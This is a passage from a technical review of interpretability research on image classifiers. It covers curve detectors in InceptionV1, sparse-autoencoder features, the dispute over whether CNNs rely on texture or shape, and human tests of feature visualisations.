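They preferred to weight each case by its activation. On that measure, curves and imperfect curves supply 55 per cent of the unit's expected activation. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. If the labels are correct, however, 45 per cent of the activation comes from images that the explanation doesn't cover. "This unit detects curves" therefore describes the unit's strong activations much better than its whole output, and the claim that nothing else activates the unit depends on most of the disputed labels being wrong.

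### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

A tuning curve plots a unit's activation against one controlled property of the image. Neuroscientists had long used such plots to study cells in the visual system, and Olah and colleagues thank Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 on their not using tuning curves and on the importance of families of neurons. For the first set of curves, Cammarata and colleagues selected photographs that activated one of the ten units, rotated them step by step, and recorded the activations of the whole family. Each unit's activation rose and fell smoothly around its preferred orientation, and as one unit became inactive, the next became active.

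Rotating a photograph keeps the same object, colours and texture. If 3b:379 responded to clocks at any orientation, rotating the photograph would make little difference. The result also counts against a preference for some texture, unless the texture has a direction. But a photograph contains many things at once, and rotating it does not vary the radius of a curve or remove the clock.

The researchers wrote a program that draws curves from two numbers, an orientation and a curvature, and plotted the unit's activation for every combination. Some of these plain drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for the photographs. The strongest activations came from curves close in orientation and curvature to the image they had synthesised to maximise the unit's activation. The drawings contained no clock, wheel or cup, so only the curve can have caused the activation.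 The researchers also drew filled shapes and coloured curves, which confirmed that fill and colour matter little.

On the plot, the strong activations form a triangle, narrow for nearly straight curves and wide for tight ones. The direction of a curve changes by its length divided by its radius, in radians, so a piece 60 pixels long turns through 29 degrees at a radius of 120 pixels, 57 degrees at 60 and 115 degrees at 30. A tight curve therefore covers more directions, so at more rotations, some part of it matches the orientation the unit detects. Straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius, partially activate the unit, but only in a narrow band of orientations.

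In the same plots, the triangles have wispy edges, where a barely visible change in orientation or curvature shifts the activation by several standard deviations. No explanation stated in words predicts this. With a margin of one standard deviation, some good curves would count as discriminating stimuli. Cammarata and colleagues call the units fragile, and they saw the same problem in the edge detectors of the network's second layer. They expect that someone who could change every pixel, instead of only orientation and curvature, would find much worse cases.

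Drawn images can also mislead when the experimenter has the wrong properties in mind. A unit in the next layer, 4a:406, looked like a detector of upward-facing curves that also responded at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. The drawing program could only make flat curves, so no setting of its two numbers would have suggested this.

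### Corners, and what each account predicts for them

Because 3b:379 responds to curves of so many radii, and a little even to straight edges, it might respond to any shape with the right orientation, which would make "curve" the wrong word. Cammarata and colleagues tested this with drawings of angles, then with a series of shapes in which the angle's corner gradually became rounder until it was an arc.

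At least three accounts of the unit make different predictions for these drawings. In the first, any edge in one of the preferred directions is enough, so an angle should activate the unit fully once one arm lines up, and neither the second arm nor a rounder corner should add anything. In the second, the unit requires a true curve, so it should be inactive for every sharp angle. In the third, the unit adds up evidence from each point along the arc where an edge runs in the arc's direction.

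Suppose, under the third account, that the unit makes five such checks, spaced evenly along its preferred arc. The arc passes all five. An angle passes two if its arms touch the two ends of the arc, and one if only one arm lines up. A straight line that touches the middle of the arc also passes one. Rounding the angle's corner brings its outline closer to the arc, so the outline passes the remaining checks one by one.

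| Account | One arm lined up | Both arms lined up | Corner made rounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any edge in a preferred direction | Full activation | Full activation | No change |
| Only a true curve | None | None | Active only once the shape is a curve |
| Evidence added up along the arc | Weak | Stronger | Rises step by step |
| Observed | Active along two separate lines on the plot | Strongest where the lines meet | Peak rises at every step |

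On the plot of activation against the properties of the angle, the activations formed two lines. Along each line, one arm of the angle aligned with the direction of the preferred curve. Activation was strongest where the lines met, at the angle that most resembles the curve. Each step in rounding the corners raised the peak activation and filled in more of the space between the lines, until the plot showed the same triangle as for the drawn curves.

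This supports the third account and makes the original claim more precise. The unit's activation measures how closely an outline follows a particular arc, and a corner follows it to some extent. Cammarata and colleagues therefore treat the weak activations for edges and angles as a natural by-product of how the network detects curves, not as a second function. They acknowledge that nobody can draw every possible shape, so the test rules out one family of rival explanations but leaves others open.

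*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) gives the same explanation for why corners can partly activate arc detectors, which is that a corner runs in the same direction as the arc at the arc's end points. The paper extracts a smaller subcircuit from a network by removing connections while preserving a unit's activations on a chosen set of images. For a circle-detecting unit called conv4:53, arcs at different rotations depended on separable subcircuits, whereas arcs of different sizes at the same rotation shared one. This would be expected if the unit were built from parts that each respond to a narrow range of orientations but a wide range of sizes. The method does not find separate subcircuits for any two sets of images. In an earlier experiment, it found nearly the same subcircuit for two random halves of a mixed set of photographs of dogs and metal cylinders.

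### Building the detector by hand

Evidence about what activates a unit gives little information about how the network computes the activation, so Olah and colleagues examined the weights between 3b's curve detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. These weights form a five-by-five grid for each pair of units. When the two units prefer similar orientations, the positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so small pieces of curve at each point along the larger one excite the later unit. Pieces with the opposite orientation have negative weights and inhibit it. The weights match the arrangement inferred from the angles, with inhibition added.

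Reading the weights this way simplifies the network. Between these layers, InceptionV1 mixes channels, applies a rectification, and then applies the five-by-five grid of weights. Olah and colleagues multiply the mixing and grid weights together and acknowledge that this ignores the rectification. They also report many small weights whose role they do not understand.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested the account by building curve detectors from scratch. They set the weights of a new network according to their understanding of the original, without copying its weights or using any training. Edge detectors feed simple line detectors, which feed better line detectors and early curve detectors, and these combine into the final curve detectors. Olah (2020), in the conference slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes a network of hundreds of neurons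 over five layers, with weights filled in by a small Python program. The network has around 50,000 weights, but the units in a family are nearly rotated copies of one another, so one rule can generate the weights for every orientation. Olah presents the exercise as a way for researchers to check that they are not fooling themselves.

A hand-built network is a harder test than any of the earlier ones because it outputs a number for every image, including images its makers never considered. It can also fail in more places, since a mistaken idea about the line detectors in an early layer would affect everything built on them.

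The two sets of detectors were compared on drawn curves, and the artificial ones were found to "approximate the natural ones" over a range of radii and orientations. This conclusion rests mainly on two sets of plots that show the same bumps in the same places. An error measured over many images would have been more informative, because two plots can look alike but differ by several standard deviations at individual points, as the wisps show.

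The hand-built detectors also lack the original's robustness to colours and textures. This is a serious gap because indifference to colour and texture was half of the claim about 3b:379. The hand-set weights capture how the network assembles a curve from edges, but not how it detects the same curve in fur, in brick or against a busy background. Some of the small unexplained weights may provide this robustness, though the experiment doesn't show that they do. A match on drawn curves also cannot prove that the original uses the same method, because different sets of weights can produce similar activations. The argument is stronger here than for an arbitrary imitation, because the hand-built arrangement was based on the original's weights.

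### Curve features missing among the neurons

Cammarata and colleagues claimed that the ten units together cover every orientation. They plotted the units' responses as a radial tuning curve, where the angle is the orientation of the curve in the image and the distance from the centre is the activation, so each unit appears as a petal. The plot for 3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. They attributed these gaps partly to double curve detectors, other units in the layer that each respond to curves in two different orientations.

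A gap could mean that the network has no detector for those curves. It could also mean that the network spreads the information over several neurons, none of which looks like a curve detector by itself. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, investigated this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned features. If x is the list of activations in the layer, the autoencoder approximates it as

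x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant, dᵢ is a direction in the layer, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i in this image. A penalty during training keeps most of the strengths at zero. The set of learned features was eight times larger than the set of neurons it was rewriting. Each strength is a single number for an image, so one can test a learned feature with drawings, just like a neuron.

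Gorton tested the learned features on the same drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations that the known detectors did not cover. This result is consistent with the earlier account of 3b:379, but it shows that the account of the family was incomplete, because a survey of single neurons had missed some of the network's curve detectors.

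The double curve detectors also became less puzzling. The autoencoder split one of them, 3b:359, mainly into three features. Two each responded to a curve in one orientation, while the third still responded to both, which Gorton suspected was a failure of the autoencoder. In two further autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties, the double feature's highest activation fell and those of the two single features rose. This trend is suggestive, but the penalty is the experimenter's choice, not a property of InceptionV1. It shows that a sparser description largely doesn't need the double feature, but not that later layers treat the two curves as separate.

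Gorton describes the work as a very early report that offers examples, not a systematic survey. The autoencoder in the main experiments covered only one of the layer's parallel branches. Gorton had expected each feature to stay within one branch, but in a later autoencoder trained on the whole layer, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight in one branch. More features may therefore be hidden across branches.

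Gorton also found that a widely used copy of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original in its local response normalisation, a step that scales each activation by the activity around it. The difference significantly changed the network's behaviour, so anyone repeating the curve experiments on that copy would have been testing a different network.

The drawn curves are also useful for testing other networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied radial tuning curves to a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts the image into square patches and passes information between them. Sparse autoencoder features in its second layer each responded to curves at one angle, and together they covered all angles. The study also found a feature in the first layer that responds to L-shaped corners, but not when the corner is split between patches. Drawing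 every corner in the same position would not reveal this, so position needs to vary along with orientation and radius.

### One continuous representation of orientation

Adding detectors to fill the gaps doesn't settle how many there should be, because orientation is continuous and a larger autoencoder could divide the circle into ever narrower slices. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that the method produces these slices and that the network represents a curve's orientation as a single continuous quantity. In their view, both the neurons and the autoencoder features split this quantity into pieces.

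Their method, the block-sparse featurizer, resembles a sparse autoencoder but groups the learned directions into blocks. Only a few blocks can be active for an image, but each direction in an active block can take any value, positive or negative. The overall size of these values indicates how strongly a concept is present, and their proportions indicate which version of it is present, such as a curve at a particular orientation. On the drawn curves, one block stayed active at every orientation, and its radial plot was a single connected region instead of a set of petals.

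Fel and colleagues allowed this block 16 dimensions and measured how it used them. Let m(θ) be the block's contribution to the layer's activations for a curve at orientation θ. A full turn returns the curve to its starting orientation, so m(θ) traces a closed loop, which one can split into harmonics. As the curve turns through 360 degrees, the first harmonic goes round once, the second twice and the third three times. They account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance respectively, or 89 per cent together.

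The harmonics help to explain how one representation could look like a collection of separate detectors. Suppose, as a simplification, that each harmonic traces a perfect circle, in a plane at right angles to those of the others. A direction in the layer that points towards the block's contribution at orientation θ₀ then has the tuning curve

0.59 cos(θ − θ₀) + 0.18 cos 2(θ − θ₀) + 0.12 cos 3(θ − θ₀)

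ignoring the remaining 11 per cent. With the first harmonic alone, the response would fall to half its peak 60 degrees from the preferred orientation. With all three it does so at about 39 degrees. Rectification removes the negative part, which leaves a single petal. Choosing a different θ₀ rotates the petal, so a family of units with different preferred orientations may all read from one block.

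The second harmonic has the same value for a curve and for the curve turned by 180 degrees. According to Fel and colleagues, this is why some families of curve-detecting neurons, which depend mainly on the second harmonic, respond to opposite orientations. Cammarata and colleagues had seen weak responses to the opposite orientation, which they called echoes, in the two layers before 3b but not in 3b itself. If the explanation also applies to those layers, their units should give the second harmonic more relative weight than 3b units do.

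One argument for blocks is that they can make descriptions shorter. With G blocks of b directions each and k blocks active, a description must specify which k of the G blocks are in use. For an ordinary sparse autoencoder with the same number of active directions, it must specify kb out of Gb. With 100 blocks of three directions each and two blocks active, this takes about 12 bits, compared with 40 for the ordinary autoencoder. The description must also include the values inside the blocks and whatever they fail to reconstruct, so using blocks doesn't automatically make it shorter. Taking all of this into account, Fel and colleagues found that blocks of more than one direction gave shorter descriptions, with the best results at two to four directions. However, they measured this on DINOv3, a more recent vision network, not on the curves of InceptionV1.

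They acknowledge that enough harmonics can represent anything, but report that the curve block is far from a random baseline. Even so, the phrase "fractured view" fits the autoencoder features better than the neurons, because the experimenter chooses how many features an autoencoder can learn, while neuron 3b:379 is part of the network and later layers receive its activation as a separate number.

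The drawn curves also do not distinguish ten or more separate detectors from one continuous quantity, because both accounts can predict the same petals. An experimenter might be able to distinguish them by replacing the block's contribution for one orientation with its contribution for another, leaving the rest of the layer unchanged, and checking whether the circle and spiral detectors in later layers respond as they would to a rotated curve. If they also did so for orientations between those the known detectors prefer, that would favour the continuous account.

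## The claim that image classifiers rely on texture

A network can contain curve detectors and still classify most photographs by something other than the object's shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested four networks, including InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet). They studied the networks' final classifications rather than individual units. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) apply the same weights at every place in an image, and were usually thought to combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects. Geirhos and colleagues called this the shape hypothesis. They contrasted it with the texture hypothesis, that surface patterns such as fur or skin matter more to these networks than an object's overall shape.

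Ordinary photographs provide little evidence of whether a network relies on shape or texture, because a cat nearly always has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur. Geirhos and colleagues first tried removing the texture. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on drawings of the edges alone. But they had never trained on silhouettes or drawings, so they may have failed because the images were unfamiliar. A better test needed images closer to photographs that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

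### A cat's outline with an elephant's skin

A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues made theirs by style transfer, which adjusts an image until a network's activations match two targets. The first target is the activations at each position for a photograph of the object, which preserve its layout. The second is the correlations between the network's channels, taken over the whole image, for a picture of the texture. These correlations capture the surface pattern without the layout because they do not record where anything is.

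The set covers 16 categories, including cat, elephant, clock and truck. It draws on 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten per category, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. A bottle has no distinctive surface, so its texture was a picture of many bottles side by side. Combining every photograph with every texture would give 7,680 images. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of them, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. In 80 of these, the shape and texture came from the same category, so 1,200 images had conflicting cues. All four networks had classified every source picture correctly.

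Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. Their instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture and told them there was no right answer. For the networks, Geirhos and colleagues grouped the thousand ImageNet categories into the same 16. The shape bias is then

n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s counts the answers that match the category of the shape and n_t those that match the category of the texture.

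| Observer | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

Deeper, wider and more compact networks gave similar results, as did one trained on a different photograph collection.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the architecture caused the texture bias by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81 per cent, compared with 22 per cent after ordinary training. They concluded that the texture bias came from the training photographs, in which local patterns are enough for high accuracy.

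### BagNets, which ignore arrangement

"This classifier relies on texture" does not by itself predict a score for any image. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a family of classifiers that comes close to turning the claim into a function. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its three-by-three filters cut down to single points, so that each of its final features depends on only a small square of the image. It computes 2,048 features for each patch, turns them into evidence for each category with a weighted sum, and averages over patches:

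s_c(x) = (1/N) Σ w_c · h(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is one of the N patches, h(pᵢ) is its list of features, and w_c holds the weights for category c. The average doesn't depend on where each patch was in the image, so a photograph of five loose wheels would give a BagNet more evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of a whole bicycle.

A BagNet classifies images by their local features without using the features' arrangement, and local features include more than texture. Brendel and Bethge's largest patches are 33 pixels wide, in images 224 pixels wide, and can hold an eye or a typewriter key. A BagNet can recognise flamingos by their beaks. One of its best cues for the tench, a large fish, is fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

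BagNets with 17-pixel patches place the right category among their five highest scores for 80.5 per cent of ImageNet images, about as often as AlexNet, and those with 33-pixel patches do so for 87.6 per cent. A classifier can therefore do well on ImageNet without using how the patches are arranged, but other networks may still use it.

Of the standard networks, VGG-16 behaved most like a BagNet. Its category scores correlated at 0.88 with those of the 33-pixel BagNet. Brendel and Bethge also scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis method that roughly preserves local features but destroys the layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent on the scrambled images, although people found many of them very hard to recognise.

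They also tested whether distant parts of an image contribute independently. If δᵢ is the change that masks part i, and the parts are further apart than a patch is wide, a BagNet must satisfy

s(x) − s(x + Σ δᵢ) = Σ [s(x) − s(x + δᵢ)]

If a classifier's score is a sum over separate patches, and masking either wheel of a bicycle lowers the score by 3, then masking both must lower it by 6. A drop of 8 would mean that each wheel matters more when the other is missing, which such a sum cannot reproduce. In VGG-16, the effects of masking parts more than about 30 pixels apart came close to adding up in this way.

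Deeper networks behaved less like BagNets. Interactions between distant parts of the image were stronger in ResNets and DenseNets, and the texture-synthesis method does not work on those architectures, for reasons that Brendel and Bethge say are not fully understood. Masking the 100 small squares that a 17-pixel BagNet ranked as most important, about 13 per cent of the image, reduced the average probability of the leading category to 0.15 in VGG-16, but only to 0.26 in ResNet-50 and 0.37 in ResNet-152. These masks still did more damage to every network tested than masks from four attribution methods that had full access to that network. The local evidence that a BagNet uses is therefore important to the deeper networks too, but they also use other information.

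Results on the repainted photographs support the same conclusion. Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested two networks on them. A 9-pixel BagNet had a top-five accuracy of 10.0 per cent, compared with 70.0 per cent on ordinary ImageNet, while ResNet-50 fell only from 92.9 to 79.0 per cent. Repainting had removed most of the evidence in small patches, but ResNet-50 could learn to use what remained at larger scales.

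### Answers that match neither cue

The shape-bias formula excludes every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose three networks classify the 1,200 conflict images, and the third picks one of the 16 categories at random.

| Network | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 180 | 960 | 25% |
| B | 285 | 855 | 60 | 25% |
| Random guesser | 75 | 75 | 1,050 | 50% |

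Networks A and B have the same shape bias, although B recognises nearly five times as many shapes. The random guesser, which recognises nothing, has a higher shape bias than any ImageNet-trained network in the original table. Geirhos and colleagues plotted the share of answers that matched either cue and warned that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks, but the headline percentages do not show this.

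Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, show that this matters in practice. They reduced the precision of the weights in ImageNet-trained ResNets in steps from 32 bits to 2, which damages the networks. As the networks got worse, their shape bias rose, but their recognition of both shape and texture declined on a separate set of images that measures each individually. One likely reason for the rise is that a damaged network guesses more, and guessing pulls the ratio towards a half.

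They also object to limiting the answers to a few categories. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, a test without a rabbit category records "cat". On the cue-conflict images, the CNNs they tested matched the shape 20 per cent of the time and the texture 30 per cent when answers were restricted. When the networks could give any ImageNet answer, the figures were 4 and 21 per cent, so about three quarters of the answers matched neither cue. Calculated from these averages, shape bias, the share of cue-matching answers that match the shape, was 40 per cent with restricted answers and 16 per cent without. Allowing any answer casts doubt on how much the images measure, but it makes the networks look more texture-biased.

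Their objection to the images mostly weakens the comparison with people. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants got 78 per cent of the shapes right but only 42 per cent of the textures, and often disagreed with one another about the textures. People may therefore have answered with the shape partly because they could not tell what the texture was. In one control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues had told people to ignore the shape and click on the texture, and most answers still followed the shape. Geirhos and colleagues took this as a sign that people find shape hard to ignore, but textures that people can't name would produce much the same result.

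Kim and colleagues' alternative, REFINED-BIAS, tests each cue with separate images. It has ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglass, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberry. The shape images are white contours on black, and the texture images are rearranged patches from inside the object. The score for each image is one divided by the rank of the correct category among all ImageNet categories, so second place scores 1/2. The average over the shape images is the network's shape sensitivity, the average over the texture images is its texture sensitivity, and a ratio like the original one gives its preference. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on REFINED-BIAS, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict set.

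The sensitivities are an improvement, since they would distinguish network A from network B. The 0.49 is harder to interpret. No image in the set has conflicting cues, so this value cannot show which cue a network would follow if they conflicted, and a different choice of categories could make either cue easier. Kim and colleagues validated the benchmark partly by checking that shape preference rose after training that they expected to raise it, and did not change after adversarial training. That is reasonable only if those expectations are right, which is partly what the benchmark is meant to test.

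### Which cue wins and which cue is needed

Even a perfect set of cue-conflict images would not show how much a network depends on texture in ordinary photographs. Suppose a classifier gives a category 4 points for a matching shape and 5 for a matching texture. An image with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture scores 4 for "cat" and 5 for "elephant", so the classifier always chooses the texture's category. But if no wrong category scores above 3 on ordinary photographs of cats, either cue is enough to identify them, and removing the texture would cause no errors despite the classifier's extreme preference for texture.

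In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) built their test around this distinction. They used feature suppression, which means weakening one feature at a time and measuring how much accuracy remains, rather than putting two cues in conflict. They had three objections to the original images and procedure. The transferred textures also carry colour and pieces of contour. The texture takes up more area than the shape because it covers the background as well as the object. And the category icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

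Geirhos and colleagues had already run a control relevant to the complaint about the background, using silhouettes filled with texture on a white background. People still classified the images by shape, and the networks' texture bias became weaker, though the overall pattern was similar. The extra textured area may therefore have inflated the effect without being its only cause. Burgert and colleagues also argue against an *inherent* texture bias in CNNs, but the original paper had already attributed the bias to the training data and shown that a ResNet-50 could lose it.

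For the new test, Burgert and colleagues chose 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. They suppressed global shape by cutting each photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a six-by-six grid. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly spares strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people classified the same images by clicking on written category names, or on a "not clear" button if they could not recognise the image. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

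| Observer | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

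Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can considerably reduce this reliance. In 88 per cent of the thousand ImageNet categories, accuracy fell more with the six-by-six shuffle than with the filter. The exceptions included corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall. Networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour, which supports the view that the features a network uses depend on its training data as well as its architecture.

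The conclusion depends heavily on the six-by-six shuffle. With the three-by-three shuffle as the measure of shape, the ResNet-50 with basic training loses slightly more accuracy from texture suppression than from the shuffle. The shuffle also adds straight lines where tiles meet. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these lines by drawing them onto the intact photograph. With an eight-by-eight grid, the lines alone cut the same network's accuracy to 54 per cent of the original, while the full shuffle cut it to 7 per cent, so the lines may account for about half of the loss. ConvNeXtV2 was much less sensitive to the lines, keeping 91 per cent of its accuracy with the lines alone but only 35 per cent after the shuffle.

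Shuffling small tiles would harm even a classifier that ignored how the parts of an image are arranged. In a 224-pixel image, a six-by-six grid has tiles about 37 pixels wide. The largest BagNet uses 33-pixel patches, and only about 2 per cent of the possible positions for such a patch lie entirely within one tile, compared with about 43 per cent for a three-by-three grid. The finer shuffle would therefore break up nearly all of these patches. A large drop in accuracy from this shuffle may mean that the network needs the tiles in the right order, or only that its local features are too big to fit inside them.

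Part of the disagreement is about what to call these local features. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as a texture, though they acknowledge that such a texture contains small shapes. Burgert and colleagues would call the outline of each bottle local shape, and they suggest that the cue-conflict result may have reflected reliance on such features. The ResNet-50 with basic training kept most of its accuracy when large tiles moved but lost most of it when small tiles did. This is consistent with a network that, much like the BagNets, depends on structure a few tens of pixels across, whether that is called texture or local shape.

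### Suppressing shape and texture equally

If suppressing shape lowers a classifier's score more than suppressing texture does, this shows greater reliance on shape only if the two suppressions are equally strong. Suppose a classifier has 4 points of evidence from shape and 5 from texture. If shuffling removes all the shape evidence, the score falls by 4. If a filter removes half the texture evidence, the score falls by 2.5, so the classifier appears to rely more on shape. Removing half of the shape evidence would lower the score by only 2, and the classifier would then appear to rely more on texture.

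Burgert and colleagues' measurements suggest such an imbalance. The six-by-six shuffle left 18 per cent of the shape information according to their edge-based measures, while a bilateral filter left 52 per cent of the texture information according to their fine-detail measures. These percentages are on different scales, so they can't show exactly how unequal the two treatments were.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, propose a common scale based on how well the categories remain separated. They describe every image with hand-designed measures of coarse and fine detail in 21 regions, without using a neural network. From the unaltered images, they then find the combinations of these measures that best separate the 16 categories, and keep those combinations fixed. Separability, J, is the spread between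 the category averages divided by the spread of images within categories. The Semantic Degradation Index is the share of J that a treatment destroys:

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean

For example, suppose two categories have two images each on a single axis, the first at 1 and 3 and the second at 7 and 9. The category averages are 2 and 8, and the overall average is 5. The spread between categories is 4 × 3² = 36 and the spread within them is 4 × 1² = 4, so J is 36/4 = 9. If a treatment moves the first category's images to 2 and 4 and the second's to 6 and 8, the spread between categories falls to 16 while the spread within them stays at 4. J is then 16/4 = 4, and the index is 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56.

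Jiang and colleagues blurred images to suppress texture and warped them to suppress shape. The warping was smooth, to avoid the lines that shuffling adds. They varied the strength of each treatment and compared accuracies at similar values of the index. All five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, so Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

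Jiang and colleagues changed both treatments as well as matching the damage, so the matching may not be what reversed the earlier conclusion. Before any matching, at one representative setting of each treatment, four of the five CNNs did worse on blurred images than on warped ones. ResNet-50 kept 64 per cent of its accuracy after blurring and 72 per cent after warping. EfficientNet was the exception, keeping 75 and 73 per cent respectively. Blurring also weakens edges, including those that mark an object's outline. By one of the edge measures, it left only 57 per cent of the original structure, so some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may come from damage to shape.

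The index may not compare the treatments fairly. Jiang and colleagues used the same 800 unaltered images to find the best combinations and to measure J_clean. With up to 512 components to combine, the fit can depend on accidental features of those images, and even a harmless change could then raise the index. If warping disturbs such features more than blurring does, a mild warp gets the same index as a strong blur, and the blur will do more harm to a network even if the network relies little on texture. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, but fitting the combinations on one set of photographs and computing the index on another would also help. Applying the index to the original shuffle and bilateral filter, at several strengths of each, would show whether the matching or the new treatments changed the result.

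## Feature visualisations as predictions

Part of the dispute over texture was about what the word covers, but some explanations use a picture instead of words. A feature visualisation is an image that a computer synthesises to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Such images are appealing because photographs mix features together, as the photographs of clocks did with curves, whereas an image made from noise should contain only what raises the activation.

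### Activation maximisation

The usual way to make these images is activation maximisation, which uses the gradient search described earlier to raise the unit's activation. The search starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step, often thousands of times. If the unit is a channel, its activation is normally the average over all its positions.

For the earlier unit with two crossing edges, f = a / (1 + a + b), the gradient is (1 + b) / (1 + a + b)² for the preferred edge and −a / (1 + a + b)² for the crossing edge. At a = 2 and b = 1 these are 0.125 and −0.125, so the next step of the search strengthens the preferred edge and weakens the crossing edge at the same rate. The search ends with a preferred edge as strong as the pixels allow and no crossing edge.

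In a real network, plain gradient ascent tends to produce noisy patterns that mean nothing to people. Researchers therefore constrain the search. Many describe the image as a sum of waves and adjust the waves instead of the pixels, which makes it easy to limit the shortest waves. They also shift, rotate or crop the image at random before each step, so that a pattern grows stronger only if it still activates the unit after these changes. To show the different things that one unit may respond to, they can generate several images at once and reward differences between them.

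These choices affect the picture, and researchers had tuned them mostly on InceptionV1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that the same settings worked badly on other networks. They therefore ran at least 2,500 steps for each set of images. For each unit, they also searched for the largest diversity reward at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did.

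A viewer has to interpret the finished picture to get a prediction from it. The viewer assumes that images resembling the picture will activate the unit, so g(x) is their judgement of how much of the pictured pattern appears in x. Testing these predictions requires a person and images that were not used to make the picture. For the two-edge unit, the viewer would see one strong edge and predict the activation from that edge alone, because the picture does not show that a crossing edge would lower the activation.

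### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first test of this kind on units inside a network. Participants looked at two photographs, one that activated a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly and one from the opposite end of its range, and chose the one they thought activated it more. They could consult reference images for the channel, which were either visualisations or other photographs. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

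| Reference images | Visualisations | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine strongest and nine weakest | 82 | 92 |
| Second experiment, nine strongest and nine weakest | 72 | 91 |
| Second experiment, one strongest | 64 | 73 |

Without reference images, people scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the visualisations helped. To see how much, suppose a person knows the answer in a share k of trials and guesses in the rest. Their accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 82 per cent means knowing the answer 64 per cent of the time, and 92 per cent means knowing it 84 per cent of the time.

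Photographs worked better than visualisations throughout, and in the first experiment people also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner with them. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference, and it mattered little whether earlier researchers had picked out the channels as easy to interpret. The size of the photographs' advantage is less certain, because accuracy with visualisations differed by ten percentage points between two experiments that arranged the reference images in the same way.

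Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the two images participants chose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the main purpose of explaining a unit is to explain its response to natural images. But a person can also pass this test with a wrong explanation. If the photographs that most strongly activate a curve detector show clocks, a person who sees nine of them can correctly pick the photograph with a clock in it while believing that the unit detects clocks.

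### Choosing between two occlusions

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a test in which that shortcut helps less. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square 90 pixels wide. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. Because both copies show the same scene, recognising the kind of scene is not enough.

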